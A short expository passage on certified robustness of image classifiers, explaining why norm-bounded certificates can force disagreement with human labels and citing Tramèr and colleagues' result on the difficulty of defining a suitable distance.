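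A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 matched people's labels on only 12% of the manually edited images, because the certificate guaranteed that the network would keep the original label. More robust networks matched people's labels less often.

A smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Replacing the bird in a photograph with a pineapple can be a smaller change in Euclidean distance than adding noise that leaves the bird recognisable. A radius small enough to exclude the replacement then leaves the classifier unprotected against the noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, since a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would make no mistakes.
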